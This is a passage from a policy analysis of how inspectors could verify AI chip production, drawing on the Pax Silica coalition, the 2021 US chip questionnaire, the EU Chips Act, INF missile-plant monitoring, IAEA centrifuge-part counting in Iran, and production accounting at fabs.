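Manufacturers already run functional tests on every accelerator, and an inspector could watch them cheaply. The tests would show whether a declared location check works, which is half of what American officials want to know, but they are poor evidence that the chip does nothing else. All the methods in this section can miss some kinds of alteration, so a clean result makes a hidden feature less likely but doesn't rule it out.

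### What a clean sample shows

If inspectors take ten accelerators at random from a shipment of 10,000 and all ten match an agreed design, that is good evidence that most of the shipment matches, but weak evidence that all of it does. If someone had altered 20 of the 10,000, a sample of ten would probably include none of them. The sample size inspectors need depends on how many altered chips they are willing to risk missing. The same calculation applies to counting chips at factories.

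Factory records can make a small sample more informative. A change in the masks appears in every chip made with them, so one clean chip is good evidence about others from the same mask set but very weak evidence about chips from another set. Inspectors would need records of which masks produced which chips, and a chain of custody to show that nobody swapped dies afterwards. The smart card industry's site security audits cover some of the same risks.

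A picture of the circuit also doesn't show what software the chip will run. An accelerator depends on firmware, the built-in software that starts it up and manages its power, memory and connections. Two chips with identical circuits can behave differently if their firmware differs, so a picture of the circuit wouldn't reveal a back door in the firmware. A firmware update can also change a chip's behaviour after an inspection.

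Nvidia publishes reference records of what its chips' firmware should be, and its attestation service compares them with cryptographic measurements from the chip. Nvidia includes this check in Fleet Intelligence. The check helps a customer who fears that someone other than Nvidia has tampered with the chip, but not one who suspects Nvidia itself, because Nvidia writes the firmware, supplies the reference records and runs the comparison.

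For the H20, Chinese inspectors would need to read the firmware's source code, confirm that it produces the version on the chip, and repeat both steps after each update. Nvidia would also have to let them, or a laboratory they trusted, study the circuit design. The Chinese authorities can buy and dismantle as many H20s as they like, but they cannot review the source code or the circuit design in this way without Nvidia's help.

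## Pax Silica and government mapping of chip supply chains

Allied governments should find it easier to share what they know about chip production than rivals like China and the United States would. Since December 2025, the US State Department has been building a coalition, Pax Silica, that could help allies share this information. Its members have agreed to protect the AI supply chain together, but their declarations don't require any member to show the others what its factories make.

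Governments had tried to collect such information before. The United States sent questions to chip companies around the world in 2021, and the European Union included monitoring in its Chips Act in 2023. Both efforts met resistance over commercial secrets, even among friendly countries.

### Who belongs to Pax Silica

*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some accounts give a longer list. *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, from neglobal.eu, includes the United Arab Emirates, which joined a month later, and the Netherlands, which took part without signing. Taiwan, Canada and the European Union were guests.

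The coalition grew quickly, and ITIF counted 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission had signed for the EU in June. The AI Opportunity Statement, a 2026 document separate from the declaration, has 35 signatories and is about spreading access to AI.

Pax Silica's membership poorly matches where AI chips are made. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is only an observer, while Paraguay and El Salvador have signed. This is less odd if the coalition was never mainly about chips, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the State Department has consistently presented it as an AI initiative more than a semiconductor one. But a group that wanted to count AI chips would need Taiwan far more than most of Pax Silica's current members.

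### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeats a Financial Times count of nine governments, but the State Department lists ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

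Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises the department's account of the text. The signatories agreed on two kinds of asset to protect. One is sensitive technology, which includes materials, manufacturing capabilities and technical knowledge. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks and the digital systems that manage shipments. They also proposed five working groups:

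| Working group | Possible use for monitoring chip production |
|---|---|
| Policies that encourage innovation | Little |
| Adoption of advanced AI in major industries | Little |
| Cooperation along the whole AI supply chain | Exchanging figures on wafers, memory and packaging |
| "Safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs | Common rules for records at ports and industrial zones |
| Security and resilience | A shared standard for protecting fabs |

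The second column lists possible uses, none of which the signatories have committed to. The department's account mentions no inspectors, reporting duties or penalties.

The founding declaration is not binding either. It sets out what its signatories jointly "encourage", "seek" and "intend". Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the new declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. It calls for stronger enforcement of policies that protect sensitive technology, but those policies are national, such as the American foundry rule.

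Neither the founding text nor the State Department's account of the second declaration gives members access to information about production in one another's plants. American officials have listed supply-chain mapping among the coalition's activities, but that could mean anything from a public list of fabs to monthly wafer counts. The second declaration might give companies a reason to refuse to share production data, because it treats manufacturing knowledge as something to protect and warns about unauthorised exposure of supply chain data. The signatories were presumably thinking of hostile states, but a company that didn't want to disclose its yields could make the same argument to a friendly government.

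### Funding and the cargo project

In March 2026, the State Department announced plans to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica Fund, which would support minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It also hoped to attract private investors and state investment funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

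The project closest to monitoring is the Silicon Highway, a system for verifying cargo shipments that would begin in Panama. The department invited bids to build it in August 2026. The system would compare cargo lists, customs declarations and shipping records, protect the records cryptographically and use AI to identify risky shipments. Companies with trusted status would get faster processing. The department offered up to $50 million for the pilot and any expansion to other countries, although the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. The deadline for bids was eight days after the announcement. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract by mid-November.

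Such a system could extend a chain of custody across borders if it recorded the serial numbers that packaging plants assign at final test. Customs officers could then check whether the accelerators in a crate were the ones that had left the plant. However, AI chips are small and valuable enough to travel mostly by air, so Panama is not an obvious place to look for them. The system would also rely on shippers' declarations, so it would probably have missed the dies that Sophgo diverted to Huawei.

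ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible results from the coalition so far but counts the Panama pilot among the notable ones.

A dispute in the Philippines shows how sensitive Pax Silica members can be about foreign authority over industrial sites. Pax Silica plans a manufacturing zone of about 1,600 hectares in New Clark City, north of Manila. In May 2026, Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency developing the site, said the United States had asked that the zone operate under American law and that American staff there have diplomatic immunity. The Philippines refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied having sought immunity and said the aim had been legal certainty for investors. Whichever account is right, a government that objects to foreign law in an industrial zone would probably scrutinize a proposal for foreign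 inspectors in a fab.

### The American request of 2021

The US Commerce Department had already tried to get production data from companies in allied countries. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, it published a questionnaire for companies that made, packaged or bought chips and gave them until 8 November to reply. Carmakers had stopped production lines because they lacked cheap chips, and the department wanted to find the bottlenecks and learn whether some buyers were hoarding.

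The questions to producers were detailed. Answers to the same questions today would reveal a good deal about AI chips:

| What the department asked producers | What the answer could show about AI chips |
|---|---|
| Which process generations and types of chip they made | Which plants could make accelerators |
| Where they made and packaged their main products | Which sites an inspector would need to visit |
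| The three largest customers for each product, and their shares of its sales | Who was buying accelerators |
| Stocks, order backlogs and delivery times | Whether a company was accumulating chips or memory |

Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that she could compel companies to respond if they did not cooperate. One option was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from American industry. It was less clear how far the government could use the act to obtain records from a plant in Taiwan or South Korea.

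The request caused particular alarm in South Korea, whose government raised it with American officials. Samsung and SK Hynix worried about revealing their customers and stock levels, and TSMC said it would not disclose sensitive customer information. The large producers had all replied by the deadline, but TSMC and the South Korean companies left out data on individual customers. The South Korean companies also grouped some of their figures by industry, such as cars or phones. The department accepted this compromise.

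More than 150 companies and organisations responded, and the department published its findings in January 2022. Median demand for the chips that buyers reported on was 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. The median buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five, so a few weeks' closure of a foreign plant could stop an American factory. Fabs were running at more than 90% of capacity, and the main bottleneck was wafer production capacity, especially for older types of chip.

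Aggregated answers were good enough to diagnose a shortage because the department could learn which types of chip were scarce without knowing every customer's name. Someone monitoring AI chips would often need the names. A report of how many processors a foundry had sold to "the computer industry" would not show whether the buyer was Nvidia or a front company. The department also did not send anyone to check the replies. The United States now gets names and quantities for some chip designers through the quarterly reports that its foundry rule requires, but it had to make those reports a condition of doing business.

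### Monitoring under the EU Chips Act

The EU Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, is best known for allowing large subsidies, but it also requires the European Commission to map the chip supply chain. The Commission looks for weak points, such as products with a single supplier, and develops early warning signs of a shortage. It works mainly from public information, data it can buy and non-confidential information from companies. It can ask companies for more, but in normal times they do not have to answer. National governments also collect warnings from important chip users and pass them to the Commission.

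If EU governments declare a crisis, the Commission gains the power to require companies to report their production capabilities, capacity and the disruptions they face, and to fine those that withhold information or give false answers. The maximum fine is €300,000, about five minutes of ASML's revenue. The act also requires companies in the EU to inform the Commission if a non-EU country asks about their chip business, so that the Commission can request similar information. That provision looks like a response to the American questionnaire.

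The monitoring system faced a serious test in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging operations in China. Nexperia sent much of its European output there for packaging, so carmakers soon faced shortages of chips whose wafers came from Germany. The EU did not declare a crisis under the act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, concluded that Europe needed better information on the chips in stock and on order.

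The Commission opened a public consultation on revising the act a month before the Nexperia dispute began. An obvious change would be to let it demand figures earlier. It can now do so only after governments have recognised a crisis, when an early warning is no longer much use. Compulsory reporting in normal times would fix this, but companies would have to hand over sensitive data every year to prepare for a shortage that might not happen.

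Even a much stronger EU Chips Act would reveal little about finished AI chips, because Europe makes few of them. Europe's most useful records for monitoring AI chip production are probably ASML's. A list of every EUV machine and its location would show which fabs could make the most advanced chips, though not what they were making. Under the present act, ASML could refuse to provide the list except in a crisis.

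### What allies could gain by sharing

Members of a coalition depend on many of the same plants. If an accident closed an SK Hynix memory plant, TSMC would soon have fewer accelerators to package in Taiwan, and chips would reach data centres in Britain and the Emirates later. Each member therefore has a reason to warn the others early about disruptions.

Their governments also hold different information. South Korea could know how much HBM its companies export, while the United States receives reports on some foundry customers and the Netherlands licenses ASML's exports. By combining this information, they could spot a shipment of memory with no matching order for logic dies, which each might miss alone. They already exchange military secrets, so they have officials with security clearances and rules for handling sensitive data.

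The 2021 request showed that trust between governments does not automatically extend to companies. Samsung competes with Micron in memory and with Intel in contract manufacturing, and the US government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025. Samsung could reasonably worry about who in Washington would see its customer list. A coalition could reduce this worry by giving the raw data to a small technical staff legally barred from sharing it, and showing governments only totals and discrepancies. Pax Silica has not announced any such arrangement.

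Allies also disagree about policy. Some Dutch officials and companies worried in June 2026 that closer cooperation would bring more limits on ASML's sales to China. A government with that concern might be slow to share records that could justify new limits.

### What a coalition without China would miss

The most public objection comes from China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security. The State Department had answered a similar charge at the launch by describing the coalition as "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

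The Chinese complaint has some basis. The founding declaration promises trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and refers to keeping "countries or entities of concern" out of sensitive systems. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the initiative's aim as competing with China. However, the boundary is not absolute, since Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a rival body that China promoted.

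Leaving China out would reduce coverage only slightly at first. Huawei's output is still small next to Nvidia's, so a coalition that included Taiwan and shared figures among its members could track most of the world's new AI computing capacity. But outsiders know least about China's capacity, and allied export records would supply only some of the missing information. China also has less reason to disclose production figures to a group that exists partly to compete with it. The World Semiconductor Council has kept Chinese companies in its emissions scheme through years of export disputes, though the data it requests from them is much less sensitive.

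Nobody outside the coalition could check its figures, and its members might not check one another's closely. A government that found an ally's largest company selling to a front for Huawei might prefer to settle the matter privately. A government could also report falsely low figures to protect its own chip maker, and the others would need access to the plant to prove it. If the United States later wanted an agreement with China to limit AI chip production, Chinese officials would have little reason to accept the coalition's totals, however accurate, without sending their own inspectors.

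## Nuclear precedents: inspectors at missile and centrifuge factories

Rival governments have accepted each other's inspectors at their factories before. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant, while Soviet inspectors watched a rocket plant in Utah. These inspections survived a serious dispute over an X-ray machine. From 2016, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, counted the parts Iran made for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency later lost track of how many parts Iran's workshops had made, and it does not expect to recover the number.

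### The gates of Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had assembled one of these missiles, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. The plant was going to keep assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the inspection scheme, they had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. American inspectors had to make sure, without entering the plant, that no SS-20 left in an SS-25 canister.

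The solution was portal monitoring, the round-the-clock inspection of what passes through a plant's gates. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. The first 24 Americans arrived at the Soviet plant on 2 July 1988. Large loads had to leave through one main gate, and the plant could have no more than two other exits, which the Americans fitted with sensors. Inspectors also patrolled the perimeter. Soviet officials had to declare a load before it reached the gate if it was big and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 missile or its longest stage.

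| What was leaving Votkinsk | What the Americans could do |
|---|---|
| A vehicle too small or too light to hold a banned missile | Weigh and measure it, then let it go |
| A large vehicle that officials said held no missile | Look inside; Soviet officials had to prove that any large container was harmless |
| A railcar that officials said held a missile | Weigh and measure the canister and X-ray its contents |
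| Any eight missiles a year, of the inspectors' choosing | Open the canister and look inside |

The right to open canisters was a deterrent because Soviet officials could not know in advance which ones the Americans would choose. Each month the American team leader reported how many missile-carrying vehicles had left and what the inspectors had measured. A Soviet escort signed the report and could add comments, so both governments worked from one agreed record.

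The inspectors did not see the assembly line and could not count the missile stages stored at the plant. A missile assembled in another city would not have passed through the gate they watched. The treaty's negotiators accepted these limits because the inspectors had a narrow question to answer, and satellites and other inspections covered missile bases elsewhere.

The United States no longer assembled a missile resembling a banned one, but for reciprocity it opened Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, to Soviet inspectors. The plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered or left it each week. The first 21 inspectors had little more than a measuring tape and a fixed rod. These were enough because the inspectors only needed to check whether large cargo exceeded the size of the Pershing II's first stage, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres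 in diameter.

### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

Setting up the American post took far longer than sending the inspectors. Soviet builders put up three dormitories and an office block, and the US Air Force flew in ten planeloads of furnishings and equipment in January 1989. An American contractor supplied 23 staff, including engineers, linguists and chefs. The X-ray machine, CargoScan, came last because Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, safety tests and operating procedures.

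In February 1990, the Soviets raised objections about X-ray safety, joint procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The last objection probably reflected a real concern about secrecy. The missiles passing through the X-ray machine were SS-25s, which the treaty did not ban, and the Soviet Union did not want the Americans to keep images of them.

On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Americans measured it and asked to X-ray it, but the Soviet side did not agree that the X-ray system, CargoScan, was ready. Both sides settled for parking the car in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments talked. On 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the car away. The Americans had the canister opened and looked inside, as the treaty allowed. Two more missile cars left that day after a manual inspection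 but without an X-ray.

Washington protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on procedural changes. CargoScan was in use by the end of the month. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's operation.

When the X-ray machine was unavailable, the inspectors could still open a canister, though only eight times a year, so the dispute did not stop monitoring completely. The two countries also had a standing commission for disagreements about the treaty, and it had already been dealing with problems at both plants. Even so, almost 21 months passed between the first inspectors' arrival and routine X-rays.

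The INF Treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001, though its ban had no end date. The American mission at Votkinsk continued longer because of START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. NTI's *Treaty on the Elimination of Their Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* records American concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 until the United States withdrew in 2019. By 2013 the treaty's own inspectors had been gone for 12 years, so its collapse is weak evidence about how well portal monitoring works.

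### Counting centrifuge parts in Iran

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a rotor, a thin-walled tube that turns at very high speed. Some designs join several tubes with flexible connectors called bellows. Both parts are difficult to make, and neither contains uranium. Ordinary nuclear inspections track nuclear material, so they do not cover a workshop that makes rotors. Under the Iranian arrangement, inspectors counted manufactured equipment, so it is probably the closest nuclear precedent for monitoring chip production.

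Iran accepted monitoring of its centrifuge production in its 2015 agreement with six world powers, which is reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). It had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those already inside centrifuges, and report every later change. Inspectors could count and number the parts. Iran also had to declare where it made them and with what equipment, such as the flow-forming machines that shape metal tubes and the winding machines that make tubes from fibre. The agency could monitor this equipment continuously. These measures were to last 20 years.

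The inventory and the surveillance work together:

parts in stock = parts at the start + parts made − parts destroyed

An inspector can count the stock of parts on a visit, and continuous surveillance shows how many parts the machines have made since the last count. If the stock does not match the total expected from the earlier count, production and the records, some parts are missing or the records are wrong. This form of production accounting fails if any of the figures is unknown.

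The agreement also covered places that Iran had not declared. If the agency suspected one, Iran had 14 days to resolve its concerns or agree on another solution. A commission of the parties then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, if necessary by five votes out of eight, and Iran had three more days to comply. Twenty-four days may be too short to remove every trace of uranium from a building, but a workshop that makes rotors need not contain any uranium, and Iran could move its machines out by truck in an afternoon.

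### How the agency lost count

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. A year later, Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives February 2021 as the last time the agency verified centrifuge manufacturing.

The cameras kept running for another 16 months. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2021) describes a stopgap under which Iran would keep the recordings and hand them over at an unspecified later date. This was meant to preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what had happened at a site. The formal arrangement expired in June 2021. Inspectors could still service the equipment every three months, while the recordings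 stayed in Iran under seal (IAEA, 2022). But an incident at a component workshop in Karaj in June 2021 damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data.

In June 2022, all the equipment installed under the nuclear deal, including 27 cameras, was removed on Iran's orders. About 40 other cameras stayed because they were covered by Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the chance of rebuilding the record had become "very, very small". According to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces “Fatal Blow”*, he said diplomats had three to four weeks to get the cameras back before their loss ended the chance of reviving the deal.

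Returning inspectors could not have repaired the record by counting rotors again. Suppose they had last verified 10,000 rotors, and two years later Iran showed them 13,000. Iran could have made 3,000 rotors in the meantime, or made 5,000 and hidden 2,000, and the count would be the same. The sealed recordings might have helped determine how many rotors Iran made during part of the period, but they could not have replaced footage from the cameras damaged at Karaj or covered the months after June 2022.

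Inspectors could still have estimated production from purchases of raw material, machine wear or workers' hours, but the estimate would have been a range based mostly on evidence from Iran. The IAEA's 2025 report concludes that the record of centrifuges, rotors and bellows "will not be possible to restore".

Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants themselves, which contained uranium and came under the ordinary safeguards agreement. As late as June 2025, they knew that Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at three declared plants, but not how many spare rotors it had elsewhere. The number of spare rotors matters most if the worry is a secret plant.

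Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined. The strikes hit a building in Tehran where Iran made advanced rotors, destroyed two buildings at Karaj, and hit a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. The IAEA once had cameras in the Isfahan workshop, according to its *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025). The bombing added to the uncertainty, because no outsider can say how many centrifuge parts it destroyed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with it.

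Another war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency still has no access to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that it inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the latest quarter, and that it has lacked continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

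The agency does not even know exactly where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants is, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report cited in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency about the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day.

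Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replies that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses the victim with the aggressor. His argument has some merit for the uranium, because inspectors were checking it until days before the first attack. But the gap in the record of centrifuge parts opened more than four years earlier, when Iran ended the monitoring, although the United States had by then abandoned the agreement that provided for it.

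### What nuclear inspectors have caught and missed

Iran is an unusually bad case. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet or Russian limits on missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. States made at most a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, and the systems detected all of them. Baker counts the INF Treaty's inspections among the strong systems.

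The IAEA's original inspections did worse. They concentrated on the nuclear plants that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while it was under inspection. In response, governments created the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and much wider access to undeclared places.

A country's own declarations are useful even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Baker cites Syria, which bought large quantities of the mineral barite and said it was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, although the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

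The agency depends heavily on national intelligence services, which have spies and satellites, for tips about secret sites. No treaty obliges them to share what they know, and Baker describes the practice as voluntary, informal and inconsistent. Because a tip can be wrong or forged, the agency needs the right to visit the site and collect its own evidence, such as dust samples that may contain uranium. Its findings can also persuade governments that would not believe an intelligence service alone.

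Baker's finding of "no known major failure" is encouraging, but it rests on only a few attempts and can't account for violations that nobody has discovered. It also concerns systems that were in operation. Iran had accepted the Additional Protocol and an unusually intrusive set of extra measures, then refused to carry them out. The agency noticed at once but had no power to turn the cameras back on.

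### How far the comparison with chips holds

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The paper mainly considers inspecting chips in data centres, with the help of mechanisms built into the chips. Chip factories are harder to compare with the nuclear cases in some ways and easier in others.

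AI accelerators are far smaller than missiles and are made in far greater numbers. When the INF Treaty was signed, the Soviet Union declared 826 intermediate-range missiles, including those in storage. Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million Nvidia accelerators for 2026, or about 16,000 a day. At that rate, Nvidia's suppliers make as many accelerators in a day and a quarter as Iran had centrifuges installed in June 2025. The inspectors at Magna could ignore any package shorter than a Pershing stage, but a worker could carry several accelerators out of a plant in a rucksack.

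On the other hand, inspectors of chip plants could accept small errors that would have been intolerable at Votkinsk, where one hidden missile was a serious violation. One hidden accelerator is harmless, but an error of 1% of Nvidia's output would be too large, since it would amount to 59,000 accelerators, enough to fill a large data centre.

**Commercial secrets.** Inspectors at Votkinsk stayed outside the plant, which protected Soviet secrets, and the Soviet Union had agreed to let them count the missiles that left. Keeping inspectors at the gate would not be enough to protect the secrets of a company like TSMC, because the number of chips it ships to each customer is itself a secret, as the American questionnaire of 2021 showed.

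The Iran agreement asked the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. That may not reassure chip companies, because Reuters saw the agency's confidential report on Iran the day it was issued in November 2026. A similar leak about a chip plant could reveal who was buying Nvidia's next product and how many they had ordered.

Cost looks like less of an obstacle. The IAEA put the cost of its extra monitoring in Iran at €10.4 million a year, which is about three hours of ASML's revenue.

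The INF negotiators could write a missile's dimensions into a treaty and expect them to remain useful for years, but AI chips change faster. The Iran agreement named eight types of centrifuge, and for ten years Iran needed approval from the parties' commission before it could test a prototype of a new one. Nvidia would be unlikely to accept waiting for similar approval, since it releases a new generation of accelerators every year or two. If negotiations over a measuring device went as slowly as they did for CargoScan, the chip it was designed for could go out of production before they finished.

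If inspectors lost access for a year and then regained it, the gap in their records would also matter less with each new generation of chips. Uranium that Iran hid in 2021 would be just as useful for a weapon today, but old accelerators become much less useful as better ones appear. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's average 2026 accelerator is equivalent to nearly four H100s, so a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would equal only about 26,000 of the newer chips.

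A controlled AI chip is harder to tell from an ordinary chip than uranium or a banned missile is from its ordinary counterparts. Uranium gives off radiation, and the banned SS-20 missile had a second stage 20 centimetres shorter than that of a similar missile that was permitted. A bare AI die has no such simple mark. After packaging, an X-ray can identify an accelerator by its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but this doesn't work for the many Huawei chips that have none.

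The Iranian case offers a partial solution to this problem, because the agency monitored the machines that made centrifuge parts as well as the parts themselves. Inspectors who cannot recognise every AI chip could still track the machines that can make them and check what those machines are producing. This should be easier with EUV machines, which only one company makes, than with flow-forming machines, which have several manufacturers and many ordinary uses. But a register of EUV machines would leave out SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies without them.

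## Counting chips at declared plants

To count AI chips, an inspectorate would need each plant's own figures and several ways to detect false ones. Baker's detailed design for such a system adapts methods from nuclear inspections. It builds on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way to check that governments and companies follow agreed rules on training large AI models.

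Shavit wants AI chips to record traces of the work they do, so that inspectors can examine a random sample of chips for signs of forbidden training. Because the inspectors must first know which chips exist, Shavit proposes a directory of every AI chip, starting with a count at the fab. Companies would track the wafers, and later the dies, from plant to plant. If any went missing, the last company to hold them would be responsible. The directory would list each finished chip's identifier and owner, and the owner would have to report selling or damaging the chip.

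Under Baker's design, states would declare their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They could keep the chips only in declared plants, warehouses, data centres and disposal sites, apart from limited time in transit. Baker offers the design as evidence that established methods could work, and does not recommend that governments adopt it.

### Matching the method to the deception

Baker lists the ways a company or state could cheat and the methods that should catch each one. These are the ones that matter for declared sites:

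| Deception | Methods that should catch it |
|---|---|
| A fab makes more AI chips than it reports | Instruments on the machines; checks of what the fab buys; monitoring at the gates |
| A fab runs machines that it has not declared | Searches for unlisted machines; comparing the building with its declared plans; checks of what the fab buys; monitoring at the gates |
| Someone removes chips from a warehouse or data centre | Random checks of chip identifiers; cameras |
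| Someone removes chips in transit | Cameras on the journey; identifier checks after arrival |
| A disposal site keeps chips that it claims to have destroyed | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction |

An instrument on a production machine could count the wafers that pass through the machine. The lithography machine is probably the best place for it, because an instrument there could also record which mask set is in use. A wafer count alone would not separate AI chips from phone chips, and AI chips are a small share of what leading-edge fabs make. Baker also suggests instruments on the power supply. These might be easier to install but would be less precise, since a machine uses electricity whichever chip it is making.

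Checking a fab's purchases is a weak test for slight underreporting. Suppose a fab buys 100,000 blank wafers a month and uses a tenth of them for AI chips. If it made 500 more AI wafers than it reported, its purchases would be only 0.5% higher than expected, and it could blame the difference on breakage or test wafers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, question whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

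Inspectors would walk through the fab with a list of declared machines to find any undeclared ones. They would also compare the building with its declared plans to look for secret rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using the floor area and the number of lithography machines to calculate an upper limit on the fab's output.

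Suppose a fab has ten EUV machines that each expose 150 wafers an hour and run 80% of the time, and each finished wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. The fab can then finish at most about 43,000 wafers a month. This figure is too imprecise to serve as a count, but it lets inspectors put an upper limit on hidden production. If the fab reports 30,000 wafers, it could be hiding at most about 13,000.

Once a chip has left the plant, inspectors can check on it by picking its identifier from the directory and asking to see it. If the owner can't produce it, someone may have secretly sold or moved it. Baker would also require sites to hold chips for a minimum period, so that an owner couldn't keep claiming that the requested chips had just left. Most manufacturers already give AI chips serial numbers. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate the governance of computing power, adds that the identifiers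 should be hard to forge or remove. Ideally, removing one would stop the chip from working.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against anyone collecting many AI chips at undeclared locations, and three against tampering with declared chips. If each of five layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a cheat, together they would have a 97% chance. But the layers are not fully independent, because several need the host state's permission. Iran, for example, had all the cameras installed under its nuclear deal removed at once.

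### A month's production account

Production accounting is the main defence against a declared fab that under-reports its output. The hardest figure to check is the yield.

If a fab processes 10,000 wafers of one AI chip a month and each wafer has room for 63 dies, it makes 630,000 dies, but not all of them work. If the true yield is 70% but the fab reports 65%, it has 441,000 working dies and declares only 409,500. This misstatement of five percentage points hides 31,500 working dies a month, even if inspectors have counted every wafer correctly. That is enough for 15,750 accelerators with two dies each.

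An outsider would struggle to prove that a reported yield of 65% was false. Yield differs between designs and usually rises as engineers learn to make a new chip. It also depends on what counts as a working die, since a designer can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest as a slower product. Chip output can depend heavily on yield. SemiAnalysis calculated that small improvements over its forecast yield for Huawei's Ascend chips would let SMIC make several million dies while using less of its capacity for them.

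Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database largely avoids the yield problem by estimating shipments from company revenue, chip prices, analysts' figures and media reports. The uncertainty is still large. For Nvidia's A100 chip in the first quarter of 2022, Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives a central estimate of about 148,000 units and a range of 113,000 to 191,000. Some of the evidence is very indirect. To estimate how many H200 chips Nvidia had made, Epoch AI combined a news report that China might receive up to a million with an American rule capping sales to China at half of sales in the United States. That implied a total of about two million, whereas an inspector with Nvidia's test records could look up the actual number.

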